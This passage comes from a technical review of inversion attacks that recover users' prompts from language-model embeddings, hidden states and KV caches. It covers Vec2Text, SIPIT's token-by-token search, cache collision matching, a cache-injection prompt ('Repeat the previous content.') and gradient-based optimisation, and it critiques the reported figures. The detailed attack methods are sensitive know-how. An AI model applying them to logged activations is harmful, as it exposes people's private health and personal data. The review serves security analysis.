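Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as needing only leaked embeddings, but the attacker can't compute E_A without the matching texts.

### Commercial models in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal*, trained Vec2Text on 8.8 million web passages for each of three embedding models: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Mistral's mistral-embed and the older GTR-base. They then attacked 800 English texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The attack had up to five rounds of correction and kept one guess per round. These are the exact-match rates, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces:

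| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

With 800 texts, the sampling error is about ±3.5 percentage points for the 47.4% figure and ±3 for the 24.5% figure. The gap between health and general instructions for OpenAI's model is therefore far too large to be explained by which texts happened to be sampled. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, so it is unknown how much the rates would vary between training runs.

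Even when the reconstructed text was not exact, it was often close to the original. For health instructions and OpenAI's model, ROUGE-L was 86.1. In one illustration, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults was reconstructed as a question about its symptoms and treatment, which still revealed the disease. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, was above 87 out of 100 for every category except code. But Elaasar and Lopes did not count recovered names or diagnoses, and they did not run the attack on mismatched vectors to measure how high these scores would be by chance.

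The health category consists of instructions containing words such as "disease" or "doctor", not patient records. Many may follow common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…". The lithium question is shorter, at 55 characters, but it's a personal statement with an unusual combination of facts, so the 47.4% rate may not apply to it.

The 47.4% figure is not an upper limit either. Elaasar and Lopes never got above 14.8% on GTR-base, the model on which Morris and colleagues reached 92.0%. Morris and colleagues trained for 100 passes through their data instead of two, tested on text like their training text, and searched for 50 rounds with eight guesses in each. An attacker who put the same effort into OpenAI's model would probably recover more than Elaasar and Lopes did, at least from vectors without added noise or encryption.

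Exact match is highest for OpenAI's vectors, which have 1,536 numbers, followed by Mistral's with 1,024 and GTR-base's with 768. Vector length might explain this ranking, but so might differences in the models' training, and Elaasar and Lopes did not test shorter versions of the same vectors.

### Why short and familiar texts are easiest

Longer passages are harder to recover exactly, partly because every token must be right. In Morris and colleagues' test on ada-002, the attack recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens exactly, which corresponds to roughly 98.5% accuracy per token if errors are independent. At that accuracy, about 28% of 81-token passages would match exactly, but only 8.0% did. Individual tokens must therefore also get harder to recover as passages get longer, although the two figures come from separately trained attacks.

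A likely reason is that each word has less influence on the vector of a longer text. In a model that averages its token vectors, each token supplies one eleventh of the result for the lithium question, but only one 128th for a 128-token passage. A wrong word in the longer text then changes the embedding only slightly, which gives the corrector less information for fixing it. Lack of space in the vector doesn't explain the difficulty, since 81 tokens need less than 6% of its capacity at 16 bits per number.

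Familiar text is easier to recover because the decoder can guess much of it. After "What are the symptoms of", the decoder needs little more from the vector than the name of a disease. This fits the lower rates for paraphrases and code. Morris and colleagues also found that Vec2Text generally did better on words that were common in its training data. But Elaasar and Lopes stress that their experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the categories differ in several ways.

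ALGEN gives a cleaner estimate of how much worse recovery gets on unfamiliar text. On web passages embedded with ada-002, a decoder trained on similar passages scored 24.2 ROUGE-L, and one trained on a different collection scored 19.1, about a fifth lower.

On collections with an average length of about 128 tokens, Morris and colleagues reported a token F1 of 51% to 65%, and Seputis and colleagues found 36% to 44% on the four they retested. That is enough to reveal the subject of many passages, but recovered names and figures are much less reliable. Morris and colleagues did not test longer texts, although many embedding models accept thousands of tokens. The lower accuracy on longer passages does little to protect a clinic that splits its notes into sentences before embedding them, because each vector then represents a short text.

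Recovery drops with length when the text is stored as a single vector, but this is weak evidence about hidden states. A log with one hidden state per token gains a vector with every token, so a longer prompt doesn't have to fit into the same space. The 92.0% rate also doesn't apply to hidden states, because Vec2Text learns to invert one particular embedding model, and a chat model's last hidden state is not a sentence embedding.

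## Recovering a prompt one token at a time

An attacker who knows the model's weights and has the hidden state at every position of a prompt can recover the prompt without training a decoder. They guess a token, run the model, and check whether it produces the stolen state. This is practical because attention excludes later tokens, so an attacker who already has the first t − 1 tokens only has to find the one at position t.

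Suppose a model's vocabulary has three words, "take", "lithium" and "aspirin", and its hidden states have two numbers each. The attacker has stolen the two states of the prompt "take lithium", which are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.4). They run the model on each word alone and find that "take" gives the first state. Then they run it on each word after "take". With invented numbers, the results might be:

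| Candidate | State when it comes first | State when it follows "take" |
|---|---|---|
| take | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.6) |
| lithium | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.4) |
| aspirin | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.5) |

Only "lithium" reproduces the second stolen state. Attention mixes in the earlier word, so the state for "lithium" after "take" differs from its state alone, and the attacker has to work from left to right. The search takes at most six trials, compared with up to nine for trying every two-word prompt. For an eleven-word prompt, the attacker would need at most 33 trials to find the right one among 177,147.

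### SIPIT

In SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates), Nikolaou and colleagues turn this search into a general algorithm. Let π be the text recovered so far, and let F(v; π) be the state at the next position, at the layer the attacker has, when the model reads π followed by the token v. For each stolen state hₜ, the attacker does the following:

1. Pick a token v that they have not yet tried at this position.
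2. Run the model as far as that layer to get F(v; π).
3. If the distance between F(v; π) and hₜ is at most ε, add v to π and move on to the next position. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The search needs at most T × |V| trials for a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| entries. Under the conditions of the injectivity theorem, it finds the right prompt with probability one, because only one token can match at each position.

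The tolerance ε allows for small numerical differences between the stolen states and the attacker's own. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens at a position. If ε is below Δ/2, at most one candidate can pass. The attacker doesn't know Δ in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small ε and raising it only if every candidate fails, or setting ε from states computed on known texts.

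Trying tokens in random order would take about half the vocabulary per position on average. SIPIT uses the stolen state to choose a better order. The attacker puts an adjustable vector e at the unknown position, in place of a token's embedding, and computes the gradient of

½ ‖F(e; π) − hₜ‖²

with respect to e. The gradient shows how to change e to bring the computed state closer to the stolen one. After each change, the attacker tries the untested token whose embedding is nearest to e. Poor guidance makes the search slower, but it can't cause the attacker to accept a wrong token, because every candidate still has to pass step 3.

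SIPIT recovered every token in each of these tests, which Nikolaou and colleagues ran on one Nvidia A100 chip:

| Model and text | Prompts | Length in tokens | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, nine-tenths sentences and one-tenth random tokens | 100 | 20 | 28 s |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 100 | 129 s |
| GPT-2, random tokens | 50 | 100 | 107 s |
| Mistral-7B with 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 112 s |
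| Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 549 s |

On the 20-token prompts, searching in random order also recovered everything but took 3,890 seconds on average, about 139 times as long as the guided search. Times for the guided search varied a lot, with a mean of 28 seconds and a standard deviation of 36. The time per token was about the same for 20-token and 100-token prompts, as the linear bound would suggest, and rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

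On the larger models, SIPIT tried about 61 candidates per token for Mistral (0.19% of its vocabulary) and about 269 for Llama (0.21%), whose vocabulary is four times as large. At the same speed, the eleven tokens of the lithium question would take about ten minutes on the 4-bit Llama model. Nikolaou and colleagues present the 4-bit test as evidence that SIPIT tolerates noise. But if the attacker's copy of the model had the same 4-bit weights, its states would contain the same rounding errors as the stolen ones. In that case, the test shows that the search works on compressed models, but provides little evidence that it tolerates a mismatch between the two copies.

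Random-token prompts took no longer to recover than Wikipedia sentences. This matters for privacy because passwords and account numbers are more like random tokens than ordinary prose.

### When one token is wrong

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) independently tested the released SIPIT code and recovered all 100 web prompts from GPT-2's last layer, at 0.65 seconds per token. The paper also introduces a variant that adjusts e until it settles and only then looks for a matching token nearby. If none of the nearest tokens passes the check, the variant accepts the closest one. When it checked up to 2,000 nearby tokens, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With up to 10,000 tokens and twice as many adjustment steps, it recovered 97.5%, but took 27.5 seconds per token.

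Most of the variant's mistakes were on common function words, whose embeddings lie close together, while it recovered words with more specific content almost perfectly. These mistakes still matter because a wrong "for" early in the prompt changes every state the attacker computes afterwards, so even the correct token no longer gives an exact match.

The attacker can detect a wrong token without knowing the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski added up the mismatch between computed and stolen states along each prompt. By the end, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude, and the sum jumped at the first wrong token. An attacker could therefore return to that position and search more widely, and would know which recovered prompts to trust. Attacks on sentence embeddings rarely allow such a clear check.

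### Ranking candidates with a language model

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues recovered prompts this way several months before Nikolaou and colleagues released SIPIT, in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025). They presented a later version, *Hidden No More* (2025), at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their attack also matches candidates to states one token at a time, but it uses a language model to decide which candidates to try first. After "I take lithium for bipolar", for example, the attacker would try "disorder" almost immediately.

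Exact matching fails on real hardware because the sum of floating-point numbers depends on the order in which they are added, and a GPU doesn't always use the same order. Thomas and colleagues therefore accept the first candidate whose state is within a threshold distance of the stolen state, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. If no candidate is close enough, they take the closest. The threshold can't be too loose, because if two tokens passed at every position, a 50-token prompt would have 2⁵⁰ possible readings, about a million billion. In the blog post *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, Pal, Choi and colleagues report that good thresholds were surprisingly easy to find and required only 50 sample prompts for each layer.

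The tests used Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 1,000 web texts of at most 50 tokens and states from six layers between the 1st and the 26th. For Gemma, the attack recovered every prompt exactly from every layer tested. For Llama, it recovered every prompt from layers 1 to 16, 99.9% from layer 21 and 99.7% from layer 26. These results are stronger evidence than SIPIT's 100 prompts without a failure, which are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

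If errors at layer 26 were independent and just as rare in longer texts, the attack would recover every token of a 4,000-token prompt about 79% of the time. Thomas and colleagues tried some prompts of more than 200 tokens and recovered nearly all of them. Most of the failures involved line breaks, hyphens or accidentally repeated words such as "the price price". In these cases, the language model ranked a wrong token above the right one, and the wrong token's state was just close enough to pass. Checking the whole vocabulary and taking the closest match would avoid these errors but take longer.

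The ranking cuts the average number of candidates to about 100 per token, and a 50-token prompt typically takes around two minutes. This works out to 2.4 seconds per token, compared with about 35 seconds for SIPIT on Llama-3.1-8B with full-precision weights, although the hardware may have differed. The ranking works less well for text to which the language model assigns a low probability. In a random password, for example, the right token could be thousands of places down the list, which would slow the attacker but not prevent recovery.

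The earlier method's published algorithm stops at the first candidate within the threshold, although Nikolaou and colleagues write that it has to score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token. SIPIT differs mainly in having a proof of exact recovery and in using the stolen state to order candidates, rather than the likelihood of the text. An attacker could combine the two by trying likely tokens first and following the gradient when those fail.

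### Three attacks on the KV cache

A KV cache holds keys and values instead of hidden states, but each layer computes them directly from its incoming states. If xᵢ is the incoming state for token i, after normalisation,

vᵢ = xᵢ W_V  and  kᵢ = xᵢ W_K Rᵢ

where W_V and W_K are weight matrices and Rᵢ is a rotation that encodes the token's position. Luo and colleagues tested three ways to get from the cache back to the text, using 1,000 real chatbot conversations and models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

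**Direct inversion** undoes the multiplication by computing xᵢ = vᵢ W_V⁻¹. In the first layer, xᵢ is the token's normalised embedding, so the attacker can look it up in the embedding table. The inversion requires W_V to be square and invertible, as it is in the original LLaMA-7B, where the attack recovered the text perfectly. Most newer models save memory by making keys and values shorter than the hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, 4,096 numbers become 1,024, so many different states would give the same value vector, and the attack failed on that model.

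The attack did work on Llama-3.2-1B, where the matrix isn't square either. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the matrix's high rank relative to the length of the hidden state. That can't be the full explanation, because values are a quarter of the length of the hidden state both in this model and in Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack failed. It also failed on Llama-3.2-3B, where values are a third of that length.

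An attacker with a first-layer cache can recover the tokens without inverting the matrix. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Shuffling Fails* that a first-layer value vector depends only on the token and the public weights, unless the model adds position information to its input embeddings. The attacker can therefore compute the value vector of every vocabulary entry once and look up each stolen vector in that list. The lithium question takes eleven lookups, in any order. Yi and colleagues use such a list to attack KV-Cloak, the defence that Luo and colleagues propose.

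In deeper layers, direct inversion yields a hidden state that isn't in any table. An attacker who recovers these states for every position can still search for the tokens that produce them. The results from SIPIT and Thomas and colleagues show that turning the states into text doesn't require a trained decoder, contrary to what Luo and colleagues write.

**Collision matching** applies the same token-by-token search to the cache itself, and the attacker needs the keys and values from only one layer. The attacker computes cache entries for 256 candidate tokens at a time, most likely first, and accepts one whose distance from the stolen entry is more than three standard deviations below the average for its batch. Stopping at the first match saves time, but about 0.13% of wrong tokens also pass by chance. If the correct token is ranked 64th, the chance that none of the 63 wrong tokens before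 it passes is about 92%. For eleven such tokens in a row, the chance that no wrong token passes is 39%.

A stronger version sets the threshold from caches of known texts. For a threshold τ and a correct token ranked r-th, the chance of success is

P(wrong token's distance > τ)^(r−1) × P(correct token's distance < τ)

and the attacker picks the τ that makes this largest. With open weights, they can generate the caches for this on their own computer.

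Trying only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary kept 96.1% of the recovery quality on Llama-3.2-1B and cut the average time per layer from 5.1 to 2.2 seconds. The lost quality may matter more than it seems, since a shortlist of likely tokens tends to leave out unusual names and drugs.

In an **injection** attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into their own copy of the model, adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content." and lets the model answer. This takes only one generated reply, but it requires the cache from every layer.

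These are ROUGE-L scores out of 100. Where a cell has three numbers, they are for the first, middle and last layers:

| Target model (attacker's weights) | Direct inversion, first layer | Collision, fixed rule | Collision, calibrated | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (same) | 100 | 50 / 56 / 44 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (same) | 99 | 71 / 62 / 68 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (same) | 0 | 83 / 44 / 56 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 45 |
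| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (original) | 0 | 63 / 23 / 41 | 87 / 12 / 48 | 42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B (LLaMA-7B) | 4 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 2 | 2 |

With the right weights, calibration raises recovery from partial to nearly perfect. This probably also explains why Thomas and colleagues, who tuned their threshold for each layer, did much better than the fixed rule.

Injection reconstructs the text less exactly. Its reconstructions averaged 0.58 for similarity in meaning, on a scale where failed attacks scored below 0.1, so it often reveals what a conversation was about but not the exact words. Luo and colleagues argue that injection would also work after the service has dropped some tokens from the cache to save memory, since the remaining tokens still carry much of the meaning.

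### What the attacker needs

The last two rows of the table show how much the attack depends on the weights. Meta trained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B separately, to nearly the same design, and the weights of one are useless for attacking the other. Fine-tuning changes weights much less. An attacker with only Meta's original weights still scored 87 on the first layer of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the fine-tuned model in the table.

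Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the attack "remains highly effective" after fine-tuning doesn't hold for the middle layer, where the fixed rule scored 23 and the calibrated one 12. The calibration assumed that the correct token would usually rank about eighth, but in the middle layer it probably ranked below 128th. This weakness hardly protects a full KV cache, since the attacker can choose the first layer. It could offer some protection, at least against this attack, to a monitoring log that holds only middle-layer states from a privately fine-tuned model. The mismatch barely affected injection, which scored 42, compared with 45 for the original model.

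The attacker also needs a state for each position, though they can work around a single gap. If the state at position five is missing, they can try pairs of tokens for positions five and six and check them against the state at position six. With a vocabulary of 128,000 there are about 16 billion pairs, but a language model could narrow these down to the most likely million or so. Longer gaps quickly become much harder to fill. In a log that keeps every tenth state, each saved state depends on ten unknown tokens, which allows up to 10⁵¹ combinations.

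Every state in the user's message also depends on the service's instructions, which come before the message. If a log leaves out the states for those instructions, an attacker who doesn't know their wording can't compute a matching state for even the first word of the message. Someone who works for the service would know the wording, and others might obtain a leaked copy.

None of these searches works directly on models in which tokens also attend to later ones, as in many embedding models, because each state then depends on text the attacker hasn't recovered yet. They also don't work when the attacker has only the last state of a longer prompt, because the attacker can't check the first token without guessing all the others.

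## Recovering a prompt by optimisation or with a trained decoder

An attacker with the model's weights can also guess every token of a prompt at once and use gradients to correct all the guesses. Since this doesn't require working from left to right, it should in principle also work on models in which tokens attend to later ones. An attacker without the weights can instead train a second model to translate activations back into text. Both approaches make more mistakes than SIPIT, but some versions work when the attacker has only an approximate copy of the model, or no copy.

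### Matching activations by gradient descent

The attacker can't adjust tokens gradually, because the vocabulary has nothing halfway between "lithium" and "aspirin". But the model turns each token into an input embedding first, and it can process any other vector in its place. The attacker therefore starts with one arbitrary vector per position, v₁ to v₁₁ for the lithium question, and looks for the vectors that best reproduce the stolen states:

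v̂ = argmin d(F(v), H), over all sets of vectors v

H stands for the stolen states, F runs the model from the input embeddings up to the stolen layer, and d is a distance, such as the mean squared difference. The lithium question has 45,056 unknown numbers (11 vectors of 4,096). The attacker computes how d changes with each of them, moves them all a small step in the direction that reduces d, and repeats this thousands of times. Finally, the attacker replaces each vector with the nearest real token:

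x̂ᵢ = argmin ‖v̂ᵢ − E(t)‖, over all tokens t

where E(t) is the input embedding of token t. If the search has worked, v̂₃ is closer to the embedding of "lithium" than to any other.

A close match in activations doesn't guarantee the right text. The search passes through vectors that don't correspond to any token, and some of these may produce almost the same activations as the real prompt. Fan and colleagues argue that injectivity should, under ideal conditions, guarantee perfect recovery once the distance between the activations reaches zero. However, Nikolaou and colleagues proved injectivity only for sequences of real tokens, so their theorem doesn't rule out a false match with other vectors.

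### Why early attempts failed on large models

Song and Raghunathan's optimisation attack from 2020 kept the search closer to real tokens. It gave every vocabulary entry a weight at each position and fed the model the weighted average of their embeddings:

vᵢ = Σₜ softmax(zᵢ/T)ₜ E(t)

The softmax turns the adjustable numbers zᵢ into weights that add up to one, and a low temperature T concentrates the weight on a few tokens. The attack recovered part of the text from the smaller models of the time. On Llama-7B, it recovered 0.4% of tokens after four layers and none after eight or sixteen (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*).

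Qu and colleagues blame vanishing gradients. They prove that, with high probability, the absolute gradients for z add up to at most 4σ times the length of the gradient for v, where σ is the typical size of an embedding's entries. If σ were 0.02, the absolute gradients for all 32,000 vocabulary weights would total at most 8% of that length, which gives the search very little guidance. Optimisers such as Adam partly compensate for small gradients, so this may not be the whole explanation.

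Adjusting the vectors directly avoids the softmax, but Dong and colleagues ran into the opposite problem of very large gradients. The gradient passes back through every layer, and each layer can enlarge it. If each layer multiplied its length by 32, eight layers would multiply it by about 10¹². They measured gradients of roughly 10¹² at layer 8, which made the search unstable and left it stuck on poor solutions.

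### Embedding Recovery and Token Basis Selection

For shallow layers, Dong and colleagues use Embedding Recovery (ER), which adjusts the input vectors directly, then looks up the nearest tokens. An optional penalty keeps the vectors from growing much larger than real embeddings.

For deep layers, they introduce Token Basis Selection (TBS). They break the embedding table down into 4,096 perpendicular directions and search for the right amount of each direction at each position. If B is the matrix of directions and z the amounts, the input vectors are

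v = (5/π) arctan(zB)

The arctangent keeps every entry between −2.5 and 2.5, so the vectors can't run off to extreme values.

Dong and colleagues credit TBS's success partly to its smaller search, with about 4,000 unknowns per token instead of over 120,000. The search is smaller than in Song and Raghunathan's attack, but ER also has 4,096 unknowns per token. Switching to perpendicular directions does not shorten the gradient either. TBS's advantage over ER probably comes from the bound, or from how the optimiser, which scales each coordinate separately, behaves in the new coordinates.

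They tested both attacks on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, with 479 instructions of at most 63 tokens:

| Attack | Layer | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| ER | 8 | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| TBS | 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| TBS | 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| TBS | 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| TBS | 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Between layers 2 and 8, ER's F1 barely changed, but its exact-match rate fell sharply because most of the texts recovered at layer 8 contained a few wrong tokens. In one, the date "2/2/2017" was recovered as "två017", which begins with the Swedish word for "two". At layer 16, ER failed almost completely, with an F1 of 7.6 on a sample of 200 prompts.

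TBS did better at layer 24 than at layer 16, which we wouldn't expect if deeper states simply contained less of the prompt. Dong and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the search, which stopped improving after 20,000 steps at layer 16 but kept improving until 30,000 at layer 24. Thomas and colleagues' token-by-token attack also recovered 99.7% of prompts exactly from layer 26 of a similar model. A low TBS score therefore mostly reflects a difficult search, and is weak evidence of how much of the prompt the state retains.

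An older attack that uses only the model's answers reached an F1 of 75.9 on the same instructions. So for short, ordinary requests, an attacker can recover about as much from the answers as TBS recovers from deep activations. But for a 384-token personal message, the older attack returned an unrelated question about managing tension, while TBS recovered most of the message.

### Prompts of several thousand tokens

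To test longer prompts, Dong and colleagues took the 25 longest from each of four datasets and attacked layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. With cosine distance and small steps, TBS recovered none of these prompts exactly, but its average F1 was 97.9 on mental-health messages, 96.7 on other medical questions, and 92.1 and 94.5 on two sets of coding problems.

The longest prompt, at 4,112 tokens, is a man's account of living with genital herpes. TBS recovered it with an F1 of 86.88. Dong and colleagues call this nearly perfect, although it means about 540 tokens are wrong if the two texts are equally long. These errors hardly protect the writer, because the recovered text still includes his diagnosis, the number of years since he received it and his partner's pregnancy, though it garbles the name of his drug, acyclovir.

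In many of the errors, the correct token was near the recovered vector but was not the nearest. In the 384-token message, "friend" was recovered as "boyfriend" because the embedding of "boyfriend" was nearest to the recovered vector and that of "friend" was third. Running the model on the three nearest tokens and comparing their states with the stolen one might have corrected the mistake.

The method also works on larger models. On Llama-3.3-70B, TBS reached an average F1 of 88.3 on mental-health messages, but took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory as on the 8B model. The reported standard error suggests that this average covers only four prompts, one of which scored 73.

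Recovery varied more between model families than between sizes. From the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, TBS exactly recovered 64% of the 50 longest prompts in one coding dataset and 50% in the other. Dong and colleagues suspect that the bias terms in Qwen2.5's attention make its states easier to invert, but testing this would require training two models that differ only in those terms.

### Checking each token against its state

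Qu and colleagues add the missing check for a setting where people pool their graphics cards over the internet to run a model too large for any one of them. In their main test, four participants share Llama-65B, and the last one receives the activations after 60 of the model's 80 layers.

The attacker first minimises

‖F(v) − H‖² + λ Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − E(t)‖²

The first term measures how far the computed states are from the stolen ones. The second, weighted by λ, pulls each vector towards its nearest real token, which steers the search away from vectors that reproduce the activations but don't resemble any text.

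The attacker then works from left to right. At each position, they test the ten tokens nearest to v̂ᵢ and the ten that a smaller language model ranks as most likely to come next, and keep the token whose state is closest to the stolen state. The language model helps recover common words such as "of". Each position takes at most 20 trials instead of 32,000.

On 150 airline reviews, the attack put the right token in the right position 88.4% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. Both of its additions mattered:

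| Version | Token accuracy | Names and keywords recovered in full |
|---|---|---|
| Plain optimisation, nearest token | 38.5% | 4.0% |
| With the penalty | 54.9% | 19.0% |
| With the state check | 65.1% | 26.7% |
| With both | 88.4% | 66.1% |

The right-hand column is more relevant to privacy. A name often consists of several tokens, and one error spoils it, so a third of the names and keywords still contained errors. In one review, the flight number JP650 became "pp250" and 28th August became "8th August".

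Almost everything after those mistakes was correct. Unlike SIPIT, Qu and colleagues' attack just picks the closest candidate, so it can continue after an error.

Depth made less difference than in Dong and colleagues' tests. Accuracy fell from 93.2% after 16 layers to 87.5% after 64. Even plain optimisation recovered 38.5% of tokens after 60 layers, so it doesn't always fail in deep layers. The step size and number of steps seem to matter a great deal, so ER's failure at layer 16 may be partly due to its settings.

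### ActInv

Fan and colleagues' attack, ActInv, uses neither the penalty nor the check. It starts from the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, minimises the cosine distance between the computed and stolen states for 2,000 steps, and then picks the nearest tokens.

The method's average precision ranged from 95.7% to 100% in tests on ten Qwen3 and Falcon3 models with up to 30 billion parameters. The prompts averaged 36 tokens in a set of general questions and 112 in a set of medical dialogues.

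The activations had passed through only the first five blocks of the model (Qwen3-8B, for example, has 36). This is realistic for a phone that runs a small part of the model, but optimisation is easiest in these early blocks. In a harder test of ActInv on the smallest Qwen3 model, with half the numbers in each state set to zero, precision on general questions fell from 99.8% after two blocks to 92.9% after five and 77.7% after seven.

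Average recall was lower, at 92.1% to 99.9%. ActInv returns exactly one token per position, so precision and recall should be equal if every token counts once. Fan and colleagues may have counted distinct tokens instead, in which case neither figure is the share of positions recovered correctly.

Their comparison on Qwen3-8B, again after five blocks, uses the average of precision and recall:

| Attack | Score | Time per prompt |
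|---|---|---|
| TBS | 88.3 | 7.4 minutes |
| Qu and colleagues | 98.5 | 9.6 minutes |
| ActInv | 99.5 | 7.2 minutes |

The added complexity of the other two attacks brings no advantage at this depth, but it may in deeper layers, which the comparison does not cover.

Elsewhere, Fan and colleagues estimate that ActInv needs 40 seconds for a prompt of 100 tokens, which appears to be a tenfold underestimate. They measured 0.2 seconds per token for every 100 steps, so 100 tokens at 2,000 steps would take about 400 seconds, which is much closer to the time in their comparison.

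ActInv was also about six times as fast as SIPIT on prompts cut to a tenth of their length, with almost the same accuracy. Fan and colleagues argue that ActInv's advantage should grow with prompt length, because SIPIT reprocesses the whole prefix for every token it tries. But an attacker could cache the prefix's keys and values, as any chat service does, and process only the new token.

### The cost of a last-layer search

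Słowikowski and Majewski's search from GPT-2's last layer improved from 66.9% to 97.5% exact match, which they attribute to the wider candidate window. But they also doubled the number of steps, and in a separate test with the original window, doubling the steps alone raised exact match to about 84%. The longer search therefore probably accounts for more than half of the improvement.

The starting point and step size mattered here too. Starting from zero or from a real token's embedding worked better than starting from random noise, and plain Adam often diverged after an early jump in the error. An attacker would have to tune these settings for each model, but could do so in advance on their own texts.

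Similar attacks now exist for models that take images. *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) separates a vision-language model's intercepted hidden states into visual and textual ones, makes a first reconstruction of the image and the text, and then refines both until their states match the intercepted ones.

### When the attacker lacks the exact weights

Dong and colleagues show how an attacker who can query a fine-tuned private model and see its activations might identify the public model it was built from. For each public candidate, the attacker trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses vectors and reconstructs them, on the activations that candidate produces for a set of texts. An autoencoder reconstructs vectors accurately only if they resemble its training data. The attacker then runs the same texts through the private model and tests each autoencoder on the resulting activations.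 The candidate whose autoencoder has the smallest error is probably the original.

In a test on about 200 fine-tuned, merged or adapted versions of Llama-3 and 13 other models, an autoencoder trained on Llama-3's activations separated most of the derived models from the others. Three autoencoders used together distinguished descendants of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 almost perfectly. However, the models listed as unrelated include a version of Llama-3.1, which the paper elsewhere treats as derived from Llama-3, so the boundary is less clear than these results suggest.

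Knowing the original model helped TBS only a little. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 to imitate the private model's activations and ran TBS on this copy. Using the copy raised the F1 on mental-health messages from 32.1 to 43.4 against a medical version of Llama-3, and from 27.5 to 30.8 against Llama-3.1.

Qu and colleagues did much better on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the public weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices called adapters. Their attacker doesn't know the adapters in the earlier layers, so starts by setting them to zero. The attacker recovers a first version of the prompt, adjusts the adapters so that this prompt reproduces the stolen states more closely, and repeats both steps five times. Token accuracy was 85.4% for Guanaco-65B and about 90% for two 30-billion-parameter models.

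The adapter estimates may not have contributed much, since one prompt's activations carry little information about millions of unknown weights. The state check is a more likely reason for the gap between the two papers. TBS depends on the recovered vectors lying closest to the right tokens, and a mismatch between models shifts all of those vectors. Choosing the best of 20 candidates can still work after such a shift, as long as the right token is among them. LoRA may also change a model less than the training that produced Llama-3.1.

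### Training a decoder on activations

An attacker who can't reproduce the model can collect texts, query the model with them, save the activations and train a decoder on the pairs of texts and activations. Dong and colleagues used T5, a public text-to-text model of the kind used for translation. A small network converts each hidden state into a vector of T5's input size, and T5 then generates the prompt.

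The main target was the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On instructions like those in its training data, averaging 26 tokens, the decoder recovered 61.4% exactly and reached an F1 of 96.9. It performed better than TBS or ER did with full knowledge of Llama-2's weights, though the target models differed.

For longer prompts, Dong and colleagues trained a decoder on only about 9,500 general instructions and conversations. It reached an F1 of 81.6 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens. The decoder needs less training data than Vec2Text, which needs millions of pairs, because it receives one state for every token and so has less to reconstruct from each vector.

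Results depended heavily on the kind of text. A decoder trained for longer on the same general texts reached an F1 of 88.8 on mental-health messages but remained poor on coding prompts. In one failed example, it recovered a request for a database query almost word for word, then filled the table that came with it with markers for unknown characters. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to text unlike the training data, but some of the characters may also have been missing from T5's vocabulary.

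Optimisation with TBS fills every position, so its errors often show up as foreign words or odd symbols. A trained decoder writes fluently but may omit whole sentences, especially in the middle or at the end. A reader who has only the recovered text wouldn't notice the gap, but an attacker who can still query the model could detect it by running the recovered text and comparing the new states with the stolen ones.

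A decoder can also transfer between related models. Dong and colleagues' Llama-3.1 decoder scored an F1 of 78.6 on mental-health messages processed by Llama-3, with no further training. An attacker might therefore train a decoder on a public model and apply it to a related private model without querying the private one. Private fine-tuning seemed to protect middle-layer logs against the search through KV caches, but it offers less protection against a trained decoder, which can read activations that are similar enough to the public model's even if they don't match exactly.

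### Decoding a single state

An attacker who has only the last state needs a decoder that writes the whole text from a single vector.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained an adapter that converts the last token's state into input for another language model, which then writes the text. The method recovered roughly half of the tokens in 16-token passages from Wikipedia, though some of those were probably common words that any fluent guess would include. It recovered a smaller share of the tokens in longer passages, although it preserved their meaning better than their wording. It also worked to some extent on clinical text, which was unlike its training data.

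Zhao and colleagues describe the decline with length as an information bottleneck. But the size of the vector can't explain errors at 16 tokens, because 16 tokens need less than 1% of its capacity. Either the model doesn't carry all the words forward in a form the adapter can read, or the decoder isn't good enough. Better decoders may recover more than these scores show.

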